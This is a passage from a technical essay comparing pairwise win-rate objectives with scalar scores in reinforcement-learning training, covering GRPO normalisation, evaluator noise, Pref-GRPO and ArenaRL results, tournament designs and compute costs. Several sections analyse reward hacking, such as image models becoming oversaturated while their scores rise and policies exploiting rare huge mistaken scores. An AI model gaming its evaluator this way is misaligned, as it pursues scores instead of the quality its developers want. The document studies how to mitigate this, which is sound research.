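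This protection holds only if the developer does not divide the graded win rates by their standard deviation, which would return both groups to −1.01, −0.61, 0 and 1.62, and if the probabilities are roughly right. If the evaluator's scale is fifty times too small, a real difference in quality will look like an even contest. Graded win rates are therefore not invariant to monotone transformations of the scores, and neither are ties based on a score threshold. A judge that reports ties directly avoids the threshold, but it must correctly identify differences that are too small to matter.

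### Small gaps and evaluator noise

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, blame narrow scores for reward hacking in image generators. Their argument starts from the GRPO update. With $\Delta r_i = r_i - \bar r$ for output $i$'s deviation from the group mean, the part of the update that comes from the scores is

$$\frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \Delta r_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\right].$$

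(This form applies at the start of a step, before GRPO's limit on large updates matters.) When the scores cluster, $s$ is small, so dividing by it magnifies small gaps between them. Wang and colleagues call the result an "illusory advantage" and argue that it leads the policy to optimize for the evaluator's quirks.

In GRPO, the factor $1/s$ gives narrow and wide groups the same total weight. If all the gaps shrink together, $\Delta r_i$ and $s$ shrink by the same factor and the advantages stay the same. This becomes a problem when the scores contain noise that doesn't shrink with the gaps. If real quality has a standard deviation of 0.10 within a group and the evaluator's random error has one of 0.01, quality accounts for 99% of the variance in scores. If the spread in quality falls to 0.01 and the error stays the same, quality accounts for only half. Both groups still get the same total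 weight, so about half of the second group's weight comes from noise.

To measure this noise, Zhang and colleagues had the judge score each output in a group repeatedly during training on one example query. They found that the variation between repeated scores of the same output was comparable to the spread of scores across the group. Because that spread already includes the noise, this would leave little of it to be explained by quality. If the noise had a standard deviation 90% as large as the observed spread, quality would account for only 19% of the variance. Assuming normal distributions, the better output would then get the higher score in 64% of pairs.

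One query can't show how common the problem is. The measurement is also a reason to doubt that ranks alone are enough, since ranking noisy scores produces noisy ranks. If the order changes each time the outputs are scored, the developer needs a better judgement of each pair or an average over several judgements.

Zhang and colleagues used a judge that reads two outputs together, in both orders. They still standardised the resulting ranks, so a group of nearly equal outputs counted as much in training as a group with large differences. With groups of 16, their method won 41.8% of comparisons on travel planning, against 16.4% for GRPO with scores. But when comparing, the judge read the reasoning and tool use as well as the answer, and when scoring it read only the answer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of comparison.

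*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) defends amplifying small score gaps. It argues that evaluators fitted to comparisons are good at ordering outputs but bad at measuring the gaps between them, so training should use the order even when the scores are close. This is right only if the order within groups of outputs with similar scores is reliable rather than determined by noise. The argument also understates how much information a Bradley-Terry fit gives about the size of a gap. A gap of 0.01 should mean that the better output wins 50.25% of the time, but ranking treats it the same as a gap that predicts a 99% win rate.

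### Changing the objective with the same evaluator

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. The baseline runs used GRPO to maximise scores from a scalar evaluator. Their own method, Pref-GRPO, used a pairwise evaluator, UnifiedReward-Think, to compare the images in each group, and GRPO maximised each image's win rate.

Training on scores produced visible reward hacking. With the evaluator HPSv2, the images became badly oversaturated from about step 160, while their scores kept rising. With UnifiedReward, another scalar evaluator, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. Pref-GRPO's images became neither oversaturated nor unnaturally dark.

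That result could come from the new objective or from the new evaluator. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a variant that kept UnifiedReward but turned its scores into hard win rates before training. They tested the models on UniGenBench, their own benchmark of 600 prompts, which uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether each image contains what the prompt asked for. They also used GenEval, an existing test of the same ability, and a separate model that rates aesthetic quality.

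| Training signal | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise evaluator | 69.46 | 70.53 | 6.52 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the relative objective is the "key stabilizing factor", but it doesn't explain most of the improvement on the benchmarks. Pref-GRPO scores 5.84 points higher than score training on UniGenBench, with 5.14 points coming from the change of evaluator and 0.70 from the change of objective. On GenEval, the objective accounts for about a quarter of the gain. The results have no error bars, and the paper gives the original model's UniGenBench score as 61.30 in one table and 60.97 in another. The 0.70-point difference could therefore be partly noise, although every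 measure in the ablation moved in the same direction.

The images give the claim more support. With the evaluator unchanged, training on win rates greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, which a test of prompt content might miss. Weaker optimisation of the evaluator doesn't explain this, since the final images had a higher UnifiedReward score than those from direct score training (3.20 against 3.14). The objective probably made training more stable in this case, but the evidence is a set of example images from training with one evaluator, and most of the measured improvement came from replacing the evaluator.

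The explanation based on $1/s$ is less convincing, because Pref-GRPO also divides win rates by their standard deviation. As Wang and colleagues say, win rates spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, but the division gives them the same spread as standardised scores. When eight images have a consistent order without ties, the standard deviation of their win rates is always 0.33, so a group of images that are close in quality counts as much as a group with clear differences.

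Replacing scores with win rates does change the spacing between images. In a group of eight, standardised scores can give the top image an advantage of up to 2.65, if the other seven score equally. Standardised win rates give it 1.53, with the rest evenly spaced below. This limits how much a single image can shift the policy, which might explain some of the added stability.

A pairwise judge's random guesses would affect training less if the win rates were not divided by their standard deviation. When the judge picks winners at random among eight equally good images, the win rates typically have a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.33 when it ranks the images consistently. The division scales these random differences up to the same size as real ones. Wang and colleagues still found that Pref-GRPO tolerates some random error, because reversing 10% of the verdicts lowered its UniGenBench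 score only to 67.92.

Choi and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open language model from Alibaba, keeping the same scalar evaluator but replacing GRPO's advantages with evenly spaced ranks. In a group of eight, the best output gets 2, the worst gets −2 and the others fall at equal intervals between them. These advantages equal $4w_i - 2$, so the method trains on hard win rates without further division.

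On summaries from the TLDR dataset, the rank-trained 8-billion-parameter model had by step 100 matched GRPO's final score on held-out prompts. A language model judge preferred the step-100 version to the final GRPO model 52% of the time. The rank-trained model also did better when both had trained for the same number of steps.

The two methods also differed in the size of their advantages. With eight outputs per group, the average squared advantage is 1.71 under the ranking method and 1 under GRPO. Choi and colleagues show that this raises the random part of the squared gradient by the same factor, and that the policy moves away from its starting point faster. Some of the faster learning may therefore come from larger steps. A fairer comparison would multiply GRPO's advantages by 1.31, the square root of 1.71.

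### A scale stretched at the top

An evaluator may rank the summaries correctly but score the best ones too high. Suppose it gives the best summary in the wider group a score of 5 instead of 0.90, so that the scores are 0.25, 0.35, 0.50 and 5. Subtracting the mean then gives that summary an advantage of 3.48, nearly nine times as much as before.

GRPO reduces this to 1.73, close to the earlier 1.62. But it also changes the advantages of the other three summaries, even though the evaluator scored them the same as before. Their advantages go from −1.01, −0.61 and 0 to −0.63, −0.59 and −0.51. The third summary's advantage was neutral and is now clearly negative, and the gap between the second and third has almost disappeared.

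Hard win rates stay at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This is the clearest advantage of comparison over GRPO, as long as the stretch is an error. But if the fourth summary is exceptional and the evaluator was right to give it a 5, the win rate discards that information, and the training step treats the summary as if it were barely the best of the group.

### Rare outputs with huge mistaken scores

Rare but enormous scoring errors can dominate an average. Suppose a plain style of summary always scores 1, while a careless style usually scores 0 but mistakenly receives 5,000 one time in a thousand. The careless style averages 5, so maximising the score favours it, but it beats the plain style in only 0.1% of comparisons.

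The effect of a mistaken score within a group depends on the method. If the fourth summary is given 1,000 by mistake and the others score 0.25, 0.35 and 0.50, subtracting the mean gives the fourth an advantage of about 750. GRPO reduces this to 1.73, the highest possible value in a group of four, but gives the other three about −0.58 each, which nearly erases the differences between them. With win rates, the fourth summary gets 1, and the others keep their order and usual spacing.

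Both methods limit the damage but still make the mistaken summary more probable. If the policy learns to repeat that error, its win rate rises along with its score. Comparison protects against chance errors but much less against errors the policy can learn to repeat, which are a separate problem for pairwise evaluators.

A KL penalty may not provide the missing protection. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Kwa and colleagues (2024) that the penalty can fail when the evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. This happens because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability, while the mistaken score can be almost any size.

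Suppose the reference model writes a certain kind of output once in a trillion times, and the evaluator mistakenly gives it a score of one million. A policy that writes it once in a thousand times gains 1,000 points on average. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.02, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is only 0.002 points. If the objective were a win rate, which cannot exceed 1, the same change could add at most 0.001, and the KL penalty would outweigh the gain.

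When errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach huge scores with little KL divergence from the reference model. If the errors were normally distributed, scores this extreme would be so improbable under the reference model that reaching them would require far more divergence.

### A higher win rate with a lower average

Comparison limits the influence of huge scores, whether they are mistaken or correct. In an example from Yu, one option always earns 0, while the other earns 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The risky option averages $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-20) = -1.1$, which is worse than the safe option's 0. But it wins 90% of comparisons, so training on win rates selects it.

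In writing, the risky option might be to regularly add striking details that are usually true but occasionally libellous. The evaluator may recognise every libel and give it a terrible score. But if training uses only wins and losses, a summary that loses because it is libellous counts the same as one that loses because it is slightly dull.

GRPO also picked the risky option in Yu's trials, with all 20 random seeds. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation picked the safe one. A group with two of each option shows why.

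- With probability 0.81, neither risky output goes wrong. The scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and each risky output gets an advantage of 0.5, which the division raises to 1.
- With probability 0.18, one of them goes wrong. The scores are 0, 0, 1 and −20. Without division, the risky outputs get 5.75 and −15.25. With division, they get 0.65 and −1.73.
- With probability 0.01, both go wrong. Each gets −10 without division and −1 with it.

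A risky output averages −0.55 across these cases without the division and 0.70 with it. The division doubles the reward for a small success and cuts the penalty for a single disaster to about a ninth of its size.

Graded win rates don't solve this problem either. The risky option's Bradley-Terry chance of beating the safe one is $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ when it scores 1 and almost zero when it scores −20. The average is 0.66, so the risky option still wins. A probability cannot fall below zero, so a score of −20 lowers the average hardly more than a score of −5 would.

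Ignoring the size of the −20 is useful if the score is an evaluator's error but dangerous if it measures real harm. A developer can't distinguish these cases by transforming the scores, so one who expects rare disasters has to keep the sizes of the scores or handle the disasters with a separate rule.

### Keeping the scores

A developer can fix some faults of scale without giving up a scalar evaluator. Fu and colleagues recommend a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward, uses

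$$r_{\mathrm{shaped}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big),$$

where $y_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is an answer to the same prompt from the reference model. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that the new answer beats the reference answer, so the method is really a graded comparison with a fixed opponent. It removes offsets between prompts, keeps small gaps small and caps huge scores at 1. It also makes excellent answers hard to tell apart, since leads of 5 and 8 points become rewards of 0.993 and 0.9997.

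Fu and colleagues tested it on Gemma2-2B, a small open language model from Google, with PPO, which trains a critic to predict future reward. After one pass through the training data, they had another language model compare each version's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The win rates below are corrected for answer length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model | Average length of answer |
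|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Score standardised with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Logarithm of the sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The starting model's answers had an average length of 899. Training on the original score made the policy almost useless by this test, even as its score rose. Clipping bounds the reward but still failed, probably because the running mean rises with the inflated scores and raises the clipping limits too. A fixed reference answer stays the same as scores rise.

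Linearly rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1 worked nearly as well as the sigmoid, so some of the benefit may come from making the reward smaller relative to the KL penalty. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the evaluator's score and raised the win rate. All these results come from the end of the training pass, so they measure resistance to overtraining rather than the best version each method produced during training.

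The benefit was smaller with GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute this to GRPO having no critic that large rewards could destabilise. Another likely reason is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which undoes most of the shaping when the group's scores fall on a nearly straight part of the sigmoid.

The logarithm of the sigmoid levels off for high scores but keeps falling in a nearly straight line for low ones. In Yu's example, with a reference score of 0, the safe option gets −0.69 and the risky one averages −2.28, so training selects the safe option. Preference as Reward gives them 0.50 and 0.66, so training selects the risky one. In the experiment, the logarithmic version used a high reference score and did not prevent reward hacking, so its better handling of disasters came with weaker protection overall.

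It is simpler to drop GRPO's division, as Baldo and colleagues do. This version, called Dr. GRPO, gives the narrow group in the earlier example a fiftieth of the wide group's weight and selects the safe option in Yu's example. But it doesn't correct a stretched scale or huge mistaken scores, so it suits cases where the developer trusts the size of the evaluator's scores.

A middle course is to adjust the small constant $\epsilon$ that GRPO implementations commonly add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Zhang and colleagues also add one when they standardise ranks. With a constant of 0.005, the advantages in the narrow group would fall by half, while those in the wide group would fall by only 2%. A developer who has measured the evaluator's noise could set the constant near the noise level, so that groups whose spread is mostly noise affect training less.

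Other methods try to identify less reliable scores. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes GARDO, which penalises images with highly uncertain scores because a policy can exploit regions where the evaluator is poorly informed. This addresses huge mistaken scores more directly than a cap does, but it works only when the mistaken scores are also uncertain.

None of these changes fixes a reward that favours the wrong output by a normal margin. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, calculate the result of adding a reward for correct answers to a reward for short ones during training. In their example, the model can answer in a style that is always short but correct 10% of the time, or in one that is correct 91% of the time but short 10% of the time. The short style earns 1.10 on average and the correct style 1.01, so GRPO ends up with the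 short style whether or not it divides by the standard deviation.

Hard win rates computed from the same totals would also select the short style, which beats the correct style in 17% of comparisons, loses in 9%, and ties in the rest.

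## Choosing the opponents and the number of comparisons

A developer who trains on win rates has to decide whose outputs the policy should beat, and this choice affects what the policy learns as well as how fast. Suppose one style of summary always scores 1, while an uneven style scores 4 on half the articles and −2 on the rest. Both average 1, and if the evaluator always picks the higher score, each wins half the comparisons between them. The steady style wins every comparison against an opponent that always scores 0 and none against one that always scores 3, while the uneven style wins half against either. Training against a weak opponent therefore rewards the policy for avoiding failures, while training against a strong one rewards it for occasional excellence.

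### When the signal fades

Comparisons with a much weaker or stronger opponent also give training little to work with. If each output in a group of eight has the same chance $p$ of beating a fixed opponent, the chance that all eight get the same verdict is

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8.$$

The chance that all eight outputs in a group get the same verdict is 0.8% when the policy and its opponent are evenly matched, 43% when the policy wins either 90% or 10% of the time, and 85% when it wins 98%. When this happens, the outputs' advantages are all zero and the group has no effect on the policy.

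Graded verdicts also become less sensitive to improvements when the opponent is much weaker. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raising a summary's score by 0.1 increases its chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points against an equal opponent, but by only 0.2 percentage points against one it already beats 98% of the time.

### Opponents from the policy and its past

The simplest opponents are other samples from the current policy, so an output earns reward by beating what the policy would otherwise have written. These opponents require no extra sampling, because training already generates a group of outputs, and each comparison provides information about two of them. The signal weakens when the samples become so alike that the judge can't tell which is better.

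In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues generate one greedy sample for each prompt, with the policy always picking the most probable next token. They use this output as an anchor and sample the rest of the group with more randomness. Comparing each output with the anchor rewards the policy for improving on its most predictable answer. The anchor changes as the policy does, but it is a single text, so nearly every sample loses if it is unusually good. They also rank the anchor and train on it with the rest of the group, although the policy-gradient formula assumes that every output is a random draw from the policy.

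Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the opponent rewards improvement since the start of training, and the win rate against it also tracks progress. The developer can generate the copy's answers once, before training. But a successful policy eventually beats the copy almost every time, and the results then do little to distinguish between the policy's outputs. The summarising model that Munos and colleagues trained ended up beating its starting model 98.3% of the time. At that rate, all the outputs would win in 87% of groups of eight.

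Using earlier checkpoints (versions of the policy saved during training) as opponents can solve this problem. A developer might replace the opponent with the latest checkpoint whenever the policy's win rate reaches 75%. At that rate, only about 10% of groups of eight would have identical verdicts. Each replacement requires generating new answers, and win rates from before and after it are not comparable. Keeping several checkpoints as opponents takes more compute but stops the policy from specialising in beating one.

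### Written references

The opponent can also be an answer from a stronger model or a skilled person. The policy is then rewarded for reaching the reference's standard, which may be well above anything in its own group, so early in training it can have almost no wins to learn from. The travel-planning test in *ArenaRL* compares each model's plans with reference plans from strong commercial models. Before reinforcement learning, the policy won only 7.1% of comparisons on multi-day trips. At that rate, 55% of groups of eight would contain no winner. The policy's own samples would still differ from each other, so a developer could train on comparisons between those first and add the references later.

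Using one reference per prompt also makes the objective depend on that text's particular strengths and faults. Using several makes the win rate smoother, but someone has to write the extra ones and the judge has to read them.

*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *ArenaRL*, tested two kinds of opponent on travel planning. Writing-Zero compares each answer with a random reference and uses only whether the answer won or lost. Pref-GRPO compares answers within the group. After training, the Pref-GRPO model won 32.2% of comparisons with the test's reference plans, the Writing-Zero model won 25.8%, and a model trained with GRPO on scores won 16.4%. All three used the same base model and the same judge, which read only the final answers.

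### Human work and imitation

When the judge picks the better of two texts, human work is just another written reference. Christiano's *Optimizing with comparisons* suggests a different use for it when the aim is to imitate people. A classifier is given one behaviour from a person and one from the policy, and picks which is human. The policy is trained to make the classifier pick the policy's behaviour.

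The best possible classifier turns out to follow the Bradley-Terry model. Let $p_H(a)$ be the probability that a person produces $a$, and $\pi(a)$ the probability that the policy does. When shown $a$ and $b$, one from each source, the classifier should give $a$ the following probability of being the human one:

$$D(a,b) = \frac{p_H(a)\,\pi(b)}{p_H(a)\,\pi(b) + \pi(a)\,p_H(b)} = \sigma\big(s(a) - s(b)\big), \qquad s(a) = \log\frac{p_H(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

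The score $s(a)$ is positive when people produce $a$ more often than the policy does. Suppose people open 30% of their summaries with a date, and the policy opens 10% of its summaries that way. Given one human summary and one policy summary, only one of which opens with a date, the classifier should assign a 79% probability that the one with the date is human. Training then makes date openings more common in the policy's summaries until they reach 30%.

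Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[s(a)\big] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, p_H\big),$$

so raising it brings the policy closer to the human distribution. This objective rewards the frequency of a behaviour rather than its quality. If people make a certain mistake in 5% of summaries, a perfect imitator makes it in 5% too. The signal disappears when the policy matches people, because the classifier can then only guess. It can also disappear at the start, if some obvious feature such as punctuation always gives the policy away and every output loses.

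Jolicoeur-Martineau proposed a similar idea for image generators in *The relativistic discriminator* (2018). In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The standard discriminator judges each image separately. Jolicoeur-Martineau's version estimates the probability that a real image is more realistic than a generated one, using

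$$\sigma\big(c(x_{\mathrm{real}}) - c(x_{\mathrm{generated}})\big),$$

where $c$ is a learned score. She argued that a discriminator that knows half its images are real should become less confident about the real ones as the generated ones improve. A standard discriminator's training does not build this in, while a comparison does so automatically. Unlike a text policy, an image generator can learn directly from the gradient of this score with respect to the image, so it doesn't need advantages.

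### Arranging the comparisons

After choosing the opponents, the developer has to decide which pairs to judge. This choice affects the amount of evaluation only if the evaluator reads two outputs together, because a scalar evaluator scores each output once, however many pairs are compared.

*ArenaRL* tested five arrangements with groups of eight:

- **All pairs.** Every output meets every other, and its win rate determines its rank.
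- **Anchor only.** Every output meets the greedy sample. The judge gives both outputs a score in each comparison, and these scores determine the ranking.
- **Seeded single elimination.** The anchor comparisons give a first ranking, or seeding. The outputs then enter a knockout tournament in which the highest seeds first meet the lowest. Outputs that go out in the same round are ranked by their average scores in earlier matches.
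- **Double elimination.** An output goes out after two losses, and the first matches are random.
- **Swiss system.** Outputs with the same record meet in each round, and nobody goes out. Ties go to the output whose opponents won more matches.

A knockout among eight outputs takes 14 comparisons, seven for seeding and seven for the matches, each of which eliminates one output. Double elimination also takes 14 if the winner never loses, because each of the other seven outputs must lose twice, and 15 if the winner loses once. The Swiss system takes 12, in three rounds of four matches.

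| Arrangement | Pairs for 8 outputs | Pairs for 16 outputs | Successive rounds for 8 outputs | Mean win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 120 | 1 | 32.9% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 30 | 4 | 32.5% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30 | 6 | 30.2% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 32 | 3 | 28.3% |
| Anchor only | 7 | 15 | 1 | 27.8% |

Zhang and colleagues judge each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgements. Before reinforcement learning, the model's win rate against the reference plans averaged 16.4% over five kinds of travel-planning task.

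Seeding matters because a random draw can eliminate a good output early. Even with a perfect judge, the best and second-best of eight outputs meet in the first round of a random knockout one time in seven. The second-best then ties with the three other first-round losers, and only the tie-break can rank it above them. Good seeding keeps the top two apart until the final.

Using an anchor has a different weakness, because a judge that only names winners can only sort the other outputs into those above the anchor and those below it. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that picks a random member of the group as the pivot. Each other output is compared with the pivot in both orders, so a group of eight needs 14 judgements instead of the 56 needed to compare every pair in both orders. The pivot's own reward is its average score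 across all its comparisons.

If the pivot ranks $k$th of eight and the judge is always right, these comparisons settle the order of

$$7 + (k-1)(8-k)$$

of the 28 pairs. That is 19 pairs when the pivot is in the middle of the group, but only 7 when it is the best or the worst. The average for a random pivot is 14, or half the pairs for a quarter of the judgements. A judge that gives scores, as Aggarwal and colleagues' does, can also separate outputs on the same side of the pivot. But those scores come from separate comparisons, so some of the consistency problems of ratings return.

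### How strong the *ArenaRL* evidence is

On average, the seeded tournament did nearly as well as judging all pairs and clearly better than using only an anchor. Its lead over the anchor comes entirely from one task, searching for nearby places, where it won 69.9% and the anchor version won 41.3%. On the other four tasks, the averages were 23.2% for the seeded tournament, 24.4% for the anchor, 24.6% for the Swiss system and 24.5% for all pairs. Each task had only 50 test queries, so chance alone could move a result by several points. The experiment is stronger evidence for using fewer comparisons than for any particular tournament.

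Group size made a larger difference. With seeded tournaments, the mean win rate was 20.8% for groups of two, 32.5% for groups of eight and 41.8% for groups of 16. A seeded tournament of 16 takes 30 comparisons, almost the same number as judging all pairs among eight, which gave 32.9%. If generating outputs takes little compute, a developer who can make about 30 comparisons per prompt may do better to run a seeded tournament among 16 outputs than to compare every pair among eight. The groups of 16 also gave the policy twice as many outputs to learn from as the groups of eight, which may explain part of the gain.

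Zhang and colleagues also trained models to write research reports, with groups of eight:

| Method | Win rate among valid reports | Share of prompts with a valid report |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.7% | 32% |
| GRPO with scores | 25.2% | 17% |
| *ArenaRL* | 64.3% | 99% |

Many reports were missing because the model filled its context window. If missing reports count as losses, the win rates become roughly 5%, 4% and 64%, so GRPO no longer improves on the starting model.

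Neither the travel results nor these isolate the effect of comparison, because GRPO's judge saw only the final answer. The later *ArenaFlow* results are better evidence that comparison itself helps. Pref-GRPO's judge also saw only the answer, yet Pref-GRPO won about twice as often as GRPO on travel planning. One of the two models that judged the final test, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, was also the judge during training, which could favour the methods that learned most from it. In a separate check of *ArenaRL*'s evaluations, people agreed with the model judges 73.9% of the time.

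The three writing benchmarks used ratings instead of comparisons. *ArenaRL* averaged 80.3 on them, against 73.6 for GRPO and 72.2 for the starting model, so training on comparisons improved the ratings too.

### Computing costs

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size, but the time needed to compare them can grow more slowly because judges can work in parallel. Wang and colleagues measured this for Pref-GRPO, with four groups of images per training step and four graphics processors reserved for the evaluator.

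| Images per group | Evaluations for scores | Time | Evaluations for all pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 3 s | 112 | 7 s |
| 16 | 64 | 5 s | 480 | 22 s |

With 16 images per group, comparing every pair required 7.5 times as many evaluations as scoring each image, but took 4.4 times as long. These times cover only computing the rewards, so the whole training step slows down by less.

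Longer outputs cost more. Zhang and colleagues compared three methods in *ArenaFlow* on travel planning, with eight groups of 16 outputs:

| Method | Calls to the judge | Tokens | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with scores | 128 | 0.29 million | 57 min |
| All pairs (Pref-GRPO) | 960 | 3.87 million | 122 min |
| Seeded tournament (*ArenaRL*) | 240 | 1.52 million | 76 min |

The call counts match a single training step with one call per pair. Comparing all pairs used 13 times as many tokens as scoring and took about twice as long. The tournament made a quarter as many calls as comparing all pairs but used about two fifths as many tokens, probably because its judge read the reasoning as well as the answers.

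A tournament also has to finish each round before starting the next. If every pair is judged instead, all the comparisons can run at the same time, so a developer with small groups and plenty of judge capacity may finish sooner that way. In the *ArenaFlow* measurements, the tournament was still faster.

Judges that reason at length before giving a verdict take the most computation. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, mainly used scores because comparing pairs takes much more computation in GRPO. Even with scores, they needed 32 graphics processors for the reasoning judges and another 32 to train the policy, and a run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours. Their groups had eight outputs, so judging all pairs would take 3.5 times as many judgements, or seven times as many if each pair were judged in both orders. If a comparison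 takes as much computation as a score, the judges would need 112 or 224 processors to keep the same pace.

The best arrangement depends on how much a comparison costs relative to an output. If the two cost the same, generating and comparing a group of 16 outputs costs 8.5 times as much as generating them alone when all pairs are compared, and 2.9 times as much with a seeded tournament. The same budget then covers about three times as many outputs with the tournament. If a comparison costs a tenth as much as an output, the multiples fall to 1.75 and 1.19, and the choice matters much less.

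### Getting more from each comparison

A developer can also ask the judge for more than a winner. In *ArenaFlow*, the judge identifies the steps that led to the win, such as a search that turned up decisive evidence, and training raises the advantage of those steps. The judge also writes down strategies that the policy can reuse on later prompts.

Wins in later rounds count more because opponents in those rounds have already won earlier matches. Giving every round the same weight lowered the mean win rate from 55.4% to 51.1%. Removing the extra credit for individual steps lowered it to 48.6%, and removing the stored strategies lowered it to 41.2%.

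The full method made 248 calls to the judge, only eight more than *ArenaRL*, which reached 35.9% in the same experiment. *ArenaRL* had scored 41.8% earlier, and the drop is probably because this time it started reinforcement learning without first training on example plans. The full method's gain depends on the judge explaining its verdicts correctly. On 200 comparisons, the judge's choice of decisive steps had an F1 score of 79.5 out of 100 against human annotators' choices. F1 penalises both missed steps and wrongly chosen ones.

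### Use by developers

Research groups at several large developers have published training methods based on comparisons, including *ArenaRL*, mainly from Alibaba, and Pref-GRPO, partly from Tencent. Zhang and colleagues also tried *ArenaRL* on data from Amap, Alibaba's map service, where requests include finding a quiet riverside bar or planning a train journey with heavy luggage. They report that Amap's "core business metric" on such open-ended requests rose from 69% to 80%, but they don't define the metric.

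Aggarwal and colleagues at Meta describe three options for the same training system: scoring outputs individually, comparing them with randomly chosen pivots, and comparing all pairs. Liu and colleagues tested comparisons mainly as an extension of their work with scores. These papers show that large developers have tried comparisons in training, but they don't show how widely developers use them for the models they release.

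### Choosing a design

The table gives starting points. The thresholds come from the calculations above rather than from experiments, so a developer should check them by measuring how often a group gets identical verdicts.

| Situation | Opponent | Comparisons | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator scores each output separately | Other samples from the policy | All pairs, at no extra cost | Errors in the scores carry over |
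| A pairwise judge and groups of up to eight | Other samples from the policy | All pairs | The samples become too alike |
| A pairwise judge and larger groups or long outputs | Other samples from the policy | Seeded tournament | Early mistakes by the judge eliminate good outputs |
| Very little judge capacity | Greedy sample or random pivot | One per output | Outputs on the same side of the opponent look equal |
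| A need to measure progress during training | Starting model, then newer checkpoints once the policy wins about 75% | One or more per output | The policy specialises in beating one opponent |
| A required standard above the policy's current level | Its own samples first, then strong references once it wins at least 10% to 20% | One or more per output | Too few wins, or copying the reference's habits |
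| Imitating people | Human work, with a classifier that picks the human | One human example per output | The policy copies people's mistakes |

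## What training converges to when preferences are cyclic

A policy that learns by beating its own outputs has a moving target, because its opponent changes at every step. Where training ends depends on whether one output beats all the others. If a summary $a^*$ does, then $C(a^*, y) > 0$ for every other summary $y$, and a policy that always writes $a^*$ beats any other policy $\pi$ by

$$\sum_{y \neq a^*} \pi(y)\,C(a^*, y) > 0.$$

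The best summary is then the natural place for training to end, even if the other summaries form a cycle among themselves. A cycle therefore changes where training ends only when it is among the top summaries.

If the top summaries form a cycle, every summary loses to at least one other. A policy that always writes A loses to one that always writes C, which loses to one that always writes B, which loses to the one that always writes A.

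### The game and its equilibrium

Game theory deals with such cycles by letting the policy randomise. Imagine two players who each choose a policy for the same article. Each policy writes a summary, and the first player receives $C(y, y')$ while the second receives $-C(y, y')$. This is a zero-sum game, because one player's gain is the other's loss. The first player's average payoff is

$$C(\pi, \pi') = \sum_{y,\,y'} \pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,C(y, y'),$$

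and the minimax equilibrium is the policy with the best worst case:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,C(\pi, \pi').$$

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that this worst case is zero. Under the theorem, the highest payoff the first player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff to which the second player can limit them. The players have the same options and opposite payoffs, so this amount must equal its own negative. The equilibrium policy therefore wins, on average, at least half its comparisons against any other policy.

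Swamy and colleagues call this policy a minimax winner or von Neumann winner, and voting theorists also call it a maximal lottery. Munos and colleagues call it the Nash equilibrium of the preference model, and they call the search for it Nash learning from human feedback.

Christiano pointed out that training on comparisons ends at this equilibrium if it settles at all. If a policy that gives every output some probability reached a mixture that some output beats, that output would keep winning and gaining probability, so the policy would not have settled.

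### A cycle of three summaries

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 80% of the time. These win rates correspond to margins of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on the scale of $C$. At the equilibrium, the policy writes A, B and C with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6.

| Output | Probability | Average result against the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0.2 × 1/2 − 0.6 × 1/6 = 0 |
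| B | 1/2 | 0.4 × 1/6 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 0 |
| C | 1/6 | 0.6 × 1/3 − 0.4 × 1/2 = 0 |

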